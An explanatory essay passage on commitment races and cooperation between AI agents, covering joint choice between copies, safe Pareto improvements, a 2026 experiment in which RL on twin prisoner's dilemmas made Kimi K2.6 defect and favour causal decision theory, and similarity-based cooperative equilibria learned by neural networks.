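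With the payoffs above, suppose you think the other driver will go straight with probability s. You can expect 2 − 12s from going straight and 1 − 2s from swerving, so going straight is better if s is below 10%. If both drivers are 95% sure that the other will swerve, they both expect 1.4 from going straight, and they both crash. They crash because their starting beliefs were incompatible, even though neither driver overlooked anything or miscalculated.

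### Can exact copies avoid the race?

Exact copies that receive the same inputs commit at the same moment and to the same thing, so neither can commit first. If they choose jointly, they compare only outcomes in which both have made the same promise. They can get 1 each with p at 1, and they get 0 with any lower p, so they make the fair promise. In Chicken, they both swerve and get 1 each.

Exploitation is a bad plan for the copies even when it works. Suppose a coin toss decides which copy commits first, and the other then chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff. If the first copy always makes the exploitative promise, it gets 2 − p and the second gets 2p − 1. Before the toss, each copy's expected payoff is therefore (1 + p)/2, or 0.755 when p is 0.51. Each would get 1 if whichever copy went first made the fair promise.

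The right promise depends on how you imagine the copy responding when you consider changing yours:

| If you change your promise, the copy… | Your best p |
|---|---|
| keeps to its own fair promise | 1 |
| does whatever then pays it most | just above 1/2 |
| changes its promise to match | 1 |

The middle row describes a follower, which an exact copy facing the same choice as you is not.

Gibbard's paper suggests an objection to reasoning from the bottom row. Suppose you have won two prizes, $58 and $67, and will get the money only if you tick the correct total on a multiple-choice test. You are good at arithmetic, so you can accept that if you are going to tick $130, the total is $130. But ticking $130 because you would like the extra $5 would be wishful thinking. Gibbard thinks you make the same error if you go straight in Chicken because a rational opponent will have expected whatever you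 do. You can believe that if you are going to go straight, your opponent expects it, without believing that if you *were* to go straight, your opponent *would* have expected it.

A defender of joint choice can reply that your copy's promise comes from the same procedure as yours, whereas the total of the two prizes doesn't depend on how you add them up. Causal theorists will still hold the copy's promise fixed, just as they held its action fixed.

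Even if you accept the reasoning, it works only for very similar agents. DiGiovanni points out that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, so updateless agents from different designers can't assume they will make the same promise.

The agents don't have to be certain that their promises will match, though. Suppose the other agent makes the same promise as you with probability m and is a follower with probability 1 − m. The fair promise gets you 1 either way. The exploitative promise gets you nothing from an agent that matches it and almost 1.5 from a follower, so the fair promise is better if m is above 1/3.

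But m has to be the probability that the other agent's promise would change with yours. If you only think it will probably try to exploit you whatever you do, you have no reason to be fair. Against an agent that promises to cooperate only 51% of the time when you cooperate, you get 0 whether your promise is fair or exploitative. So you might as well try to exploit it, in case it turns out to be a follower.

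### Trying a joint policy first

Agents that aren't copies could protect themselves by making exploitation unprofitable. Each agent's program first checks whether the other's accepts the same joint policy, such as both cooperating. If it does, both follow the policy. If it doesn't, each responds in a way that leaves the other worse off than accepting would have.

Suppose you meet an agent that promises to cooperate with probability 0.51 if you cooperate. If you always cooperate, it gets 1.49. If you cooperate only two-thirds of the time, it gets about 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it would have got by accepting the joint policy. Your own payoff falls only slightly, from 0.02 to 0.013.

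The same response lowers your own payoff more in Chicken. If the other driver has committed to going straight, you can go straight 10% of the time. This reduces their expected payoff from 2 to 0.8, which is less than the 1 they would have got if you had both swerved. But your own expected payoff falls from −1 to −1.9, because you sometimes crash.

This proposal doesn't require the agents to be identical, but DiGiovanni thinks it solves the problem only if we assume either that nearly everyone adopts the same fair policy or that opponents will choose their policies in response to yours. You have deliberately avoided choosing your policy in response to theirs, so you can't be very confident that they won't do the same. If the other driver threw out the steering wheel without considering how you would respond, your willingness to crash couldn't have deterred them, and by crashing you lose an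 extra 0.9 and gain nothing.

The agents also have to agree on which joint policy is fair. That is easy in a symmetric game like the prisoner's dilemma, but harder if they have different options or want different things. DiGiovanni discusses a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents whose ideas of fairness differ slightly. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 each, then lists others it would accept, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other agent, then 96 and 98. Each step leaves both agents worse off, but the one making the list loses more, so neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. If both make similar lists, they should meet at an outcome that is somewhat wasteful but better than a fight.

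DiGiovanni objects that an agent might do better by refusing to take part in a procedure that makes disagreement safe. If the agent is confident that you would back down from a serious fight, it may not want the procedure, because you could then safely demand more. You could promise not to demand more, but the agent would have to check what you would have demanded if it had refused, which is difficult.

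*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes another way to limit the damage. Two agents divide a pie, and each commits to a share before looking at the other's commitment. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other has above 49%. Each then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so a small overlap wastes 6% of the pie instead of starting a war. In general, if both claim D%, with D above 50, each keeps (200 − 3D)%, with a minimum of zero. They would keep 20% each if both claimed 60%, and nothing if both claimed two-thirds or more.

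After publishing the post, its author found what might be a fatal flaw. The race starts again if everyone commits with one exception, which is to give in to any agent that made itself immovable before it could have known about the exception. Agents that make themselves immovable in ignorance will then win. The exception seems harmless to add because it can't have encouraged these agents.

Agents that can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make their disagreements less harmful. In a safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the players commit in advance to replace their game with one that has the same structure but gives everyone a better payoff in each corresponding outcome. They don't have to predict how they will play. The structure has to stay the same because the players may otherwise play differently. For example, if only the payoff for crashing in Chicken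 changed from −10 to −5, a driver would go straight when it thought the other driver was less than 20% likely to do so, instead of less than 10%.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) uses payments between players to construct a replacement for a version of Chicken in which they can also concede. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments the players can verify afterwards.

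The method doesn't help in every game. If keeping the structure means rescaling each player's payoffs, the method can't improve the Chicken table above or the standard prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation already gives the players the largest possible total, and any rescaling that made mutual defection less bad would reduce what a lone defector gets.

### Reasoning about each other as learning

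Demski suspects that agents can't reach a good equilibrium without learning about each other. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times, in reality or in their imagination. Even FairBot fits this description if you treat "there is a proof that the other program cooperates" as meaning that the other program has cooperated in every imagined round so far. FairBot then becomes "grim trigger", a strategy for repeated games that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round.

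Learning can help agents that have made exploitative promises. Two simulation programs that start by cooperating with probability 0.01 and otherwise promise p = 0.51 get about 0.02 each. If each can revise its promise while the other's stays fixed, its best revision is p = 1 when the other's promise is above about 0.505, and p = 0 when it is below. The first program to revise therefore moves to 1, although it gains only about 0.0002. The second then does much better by moving to 1 as well, and they get 1 each. If both had started at 0.5, the first would have moved to 0, and then so would the second.

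This doesn't require the programs to be copies, but they must be willing to revise their promises, and an agent that has truly committed can't. Agents could imagine the revisions before they commit, but then they would be learning about each other, which gives each a chance to influence the other.

Imagined repetition also creates many new equilibria, including bad ones, so agents still need some way to end up in a good one. Demski's earlier post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) describes a strategy called NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it expects the other player to. Two NicerBots push each other up to full cooperation, much as two agents making exploitative promises push each other down to defection. But two NicerBots aren't in equilibrium, because either could do better by switching strategies. If a player cooperates 99% of the time against a NicerBot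 that cooperates 1 percentage point more often, the player gets 1.01, which is more than it would get by always cooperating.

In the same post, Demski proposes that an agent think for a short time, choose a policy, and then use the policy to decide how to act on what it works out later. If it chooses too early, its beliefs may be too poor to pick a sensible policy, but if it waits too long, it may already know something it would have been better off ignoring. Demski calls this a "dirty trick" because the method has no rule for how long to think first. Exact copies will stop thinking at the same point, but agents that stop at different points may play very differently.

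## Does training a model against its own copies teach it to cooperate?

In the most direct experiment so far, researchers in 2026 trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Kimi learned to defect and became more likely to call causal decision theory (CDT) the correct decision theory.

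Kimi often cooperates with its copies unless it is trained not to. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a game with 1 added to each of the standard payoffs, and told each model how similar its decision-making was to the other player's. Kimi always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with a sharp switch in between.

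To model this, Kundu and colleagues treat the similarity score as the probability b that the other player changes strategy whenever you do. If you both plan to cooperate and you switch to defecting, your expected payoff is 2(1 − b) under the standard payoffs, so you have no reason to switch once b reaches 1/2. Some of the cooperation they observed was less justified, though, because Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses.

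### How the training worked

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They wrote 32 prompts, and in each they told Kimi that the other player was the same model, with the same weights and the same prompt. In one, two market stalls each decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. In another, each player writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoid words like "prisoner" and "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. By my count, 16 of the prompts use the standard payoffs, and the other 16 raise the lone defector's payoff from 2 to 10.

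At each step, Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt. The procedure scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's mean. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged.

All 16 attempts come from the same model, Kimi, so each has the same probability of cooperating. But Kimi generates its answers partly at random, so some attempts in a group can cooperate while others defect.

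### Why the grading rewards defection

Suppose k of the n attempts in a group cooperate. With the standard payoffs, the grades are:

- Cooperator: [(k − 1) − (n − k)]/(n − 1)
- Defector: 2k/(n − 1)

A defector's grade exceeds a cooperator's by (n + 1)/(n − 1), whatever k is. For a group of 16, the difference is 17/15, or about 1.13. For example, if 12 attempts cooperate, each cooperator gets 0.47 and each defector gets 1.6. Cooperators score below the mean of 0.75 and defectors score above it, so the procedure makes defecting more likely.

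Defecting normally gains you exactly 1. The extra 2/15 appears because no attempt plays against itself, so a defector faces one more cooperator than a cooperator does. In the prompts with the larger temptation, the defector's advantage is (8k + 17)/15 when the group has k cooperators, so it ranges from 1.67 with one cooperator to 9.13 with fifteen.

If all 16 attempts cooperate, they all get 1, which is also the mean, so the procedure reinforces nothing. The same happens if they all defect and get 0. So Kimi learns only from mixed groups, where defectors always score higher than cooperators. Reinforcing attempts by their raw grades would make the training noisier but would still favour defection on average. If the model cooperates 90% of the time and the group is large, cooperators average 0.8 and defectors 1.8.

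This training procedure evaluates each attempt unilaterally. A single attempt gains by defecting if the others stay the same. But Kimi plays both sides, so an update that makes it less likely to cooperate also makes its copies less likely to cooperate, and the average payoff falls. Kimi's average reward did fall during training. As a commenter on the post points out, the final model would still do better than the original against any fixed opponent.

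Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), prove a related result about learners that estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, every action the policy takes must be optimal given that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, the learner can settle only on defection. Kimi's training used a different kind of algorithm, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it, but the grades favour defection for the same reason.

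### What changed in Kimi's answers

The researchers published Kimi's reasoning about the market stalls at three points in training. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi identified slashing prices as the dominant option but chose to hold, because the other stall would make the same choice. At step 70, it chose to slash, while still predicting that its copy would reason the same way and that both would end up with 0, as in the original argument for defecting.

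Kimi was also asked 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT. When it didn't choose CDT, it mostly chose FDT or UDT, not EDT.

For a broader measure they used DTBench, a benchmark Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024. One part tests how well a model reasons about decision theory, and Kimi still answered just under 90% of those questions correctly after training. The other part has 130 questions about attitudes, and each answer is scored as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Not all the questions name the theories. One might be about whether to vote in an election, for instance, with voting scored as the answer EDT favours.

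After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT-only to CDT-only, 2 had moved the other way, and 1 had moved from neither to CDT-only. Of the 24, only 3 were answers to questions about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. The other questions were 7 with a predictor, 8 with several parties, 3 about stag hunts (games where cooperating gives the best outcome if everyone does it) and 3 that were abstract. The change therefore extended well beyond the game Kimi had trained on.

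The count is fairly coarse, because Kimi's answer to the same question can vary. One question, which includes the information that LessWrong users heavily favour one-boxing, is whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT in 11.8% of about 1,000 samples before training and 25.4% of about 1,000 afterwards, but the benchmark counted its answer as EDT both times. Random variation could explain some of the 24 changes, though it would be unlikely to produce so few changes in the other direction.

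Whether Kimi expressed its new view also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Before training, none of its answers called cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational. Afterwards, 18 out of 20 did. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to argue for cooperation again.

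### Did Kimi learn CDT or just learn to defect?

Defecting in these games doesn't always show that a player follows CDT. Even joint choice recommends some defection when the temptation is large enough. In the half of the prompts where a lone defector gets 10, copies that randomise independently do best by cooperating with probability 9/16, which gets them about 2.53 each. But joint choice never recommends defecting every time, which is what Kimi learned to do.

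The researchers discuss a similar case as a possible weakness in a defence against this kind of training. Suppose you teach a model to choose whatever policy it would selfishly want all its instances to follow. With the standard payoffs it always cooperates, so there are no defections to reinforce. But if the lone defector gets 4, the best policy is to cooperate 75% of the time, and training can reinforce the model's defections the other 25% of the time.

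EDT can also recommend defecting with the standard payoffs, because Kimi's copies share a probability of cooperating but don't always act alike. If you know that probability exactly, you learn nothing about the copy's act from your own, so EDT recommends defecting. If you initially consider every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, cooperating raises your estimate to 2/3 and defecting lowers it to 1/3. The difference of 1/3 is less than the 1/2 needed for cooperation, so EDT still recommends defecting. If you know only that the probability is either 0 or 1, you can infer exactly what the copy will do from your own act, and EDT recommends cooperating.

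The attempts in a training group all share one probability of cooperating, so comparing them is like reasoning as an EDT agent that already knows how likely it is to cooperate. Some readers of the post therefore disagreed about whether the procedure teaches CDT or a version of EDT that defects. Another reader suggested that Kimi may just associate CDT with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas. That could explain why it endorsed CDT after learning to defect, even if it hadn't adopted causal reasoning more generally. The answers about predictors are some evidence against this but don't rule it out.

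### Would ordinary training have the same effect?

The researchers say their experiment shows only that the effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment and chose a grading method that would make the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their models on games that so closely resemble a twin prisoner's dilemma. More realistic training with several agents might push towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, although there could be much more of it. Other training might also easily override the effect. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

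They don't expect the details of the grading to change the direction of the result. Pairing off the attempts would be less stable, because in a group of four, the two cooperators might play each other, leaving the two defectors to play each other. The procedure would then reinforce cooperation at that step, but it would still favour defection on average.

Kundu and colleagues note that more capable models have so far tended to favour EDT over CDT. One of DTBench's developers, commenting on the Kimi post, takes this as evidence that companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of training.

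Rewarding the copies as a team would favor cooperation. If each attempt's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, cooperating adds 1 to that sum whatever the other player does. With the same groups of 16, a cooperator would then outscore a defector by 14/15. Caring about each other's sentences helped Schwarz's twins for the same reason.

You could instead keep the payoffs and make the copies act alike. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggests giving both copies the same random numbers, so that they always make the same move. Attempts that cooperate would then get 1 and attempts that defect would get 0, so training would favour cooperation. The commenter accepts that nobody trains models this way.

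Another possibility is to make small random changes to a model's weights, let each new version play against itself, and keep the versions that score best. A version that cooperates with probability p scores p on average, so selection would favour versions that cooperate more often. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead changes how the agent reasons. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and can treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

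### Letting policies respond to their differences

Training can also produce cooperation between separate agents if each can respond to changes in the other. In program equilibrium, agents can do this because they read each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, shows that a single number measuring how different the two players' policies are can be enough. Each player submits a policy, which then observes this number and maps it to an action, so the policy is a response rule.

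In the simplest version, each policy cooperates if the number it observes is no higher than some threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. This is what happens if you lower yours while the other player's stays at 1:

| Your threshold | You cooperate | Other cooperates | You get |
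|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering your threshold makes you defect more often, but it also makes the two players' policies less similar, so the other player defects more often too. With the standard payoffs, you break even at best, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If cooperating gave the other player 3 instead of 2, lowering your threshold at all would leave you worse off.

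Other equilibria remain with this noise. The players can share any threshold above 0 and up to 1, or they can both always defect. If the noise instead follows a bell curve, the standard payoffs allow an equilibrium only when both players have the same threshold and it is no higher than the curve's peak, so they cooperate at most half the time.

With a suitable measure of difference, the players can reach the same range of outcomes as programs that read each other's code, including lopsided ones. For example, one player can always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. But the measure that supports this outcome is strange, because under it one of the policies is closer to the other player's policy than to an exact copy of itself.

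The paper excludes such results by requiring that the similarity measure treat both players alike, that no policy count as more similar to yours than a copy does, and that high similarity values give little information about the other policy. Then, in symmetric games whose payoffs separate as they do in the standard games, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. Otherwise, the player getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

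### Can networks learn to cooperate this way?

The same paper tested whether machine learning could find these equilibria in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. Each player's move was a mathematical function, which counted as more or less cooperative depending on how close it was to two target functions. Each player got −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. Two neural networks observed a noisy measure of how much they differed from each other and took turns improving their payoffs against each other.

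Starting from random networks, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. Defecting is the best response to a network that doesn't yet reward similarity, so training didn't push either network to start cooperating with similar opponents.

The researchers then tried pretraining each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect as it grew. When the pretrained networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative outcome. The average payoff was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two players' payoffs were usually almost equal by the end.

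In pretraining, a network trains against its own copy. Changing its weights changes the copy too, so the choice is joint, and the network can learn that cooperating leads to a higher reward. Once the two networks take turns training, each update leaves the other's weights alone, but the other's behaviour can still change because it observes the new difference between them. In Kimi's grading, neither kind of change occurs. It compares a cooperating attempt with a defecting one against nearly the same opponents, none of which respond to whether the attempt cooperates.

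The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they began training against each other. The method may also fail in games where random networks don't represent trained opponents well. A network that has learned only to tell copies from random networks may cooperate with opponents that aren't similar enough to it, which could then exploit it.
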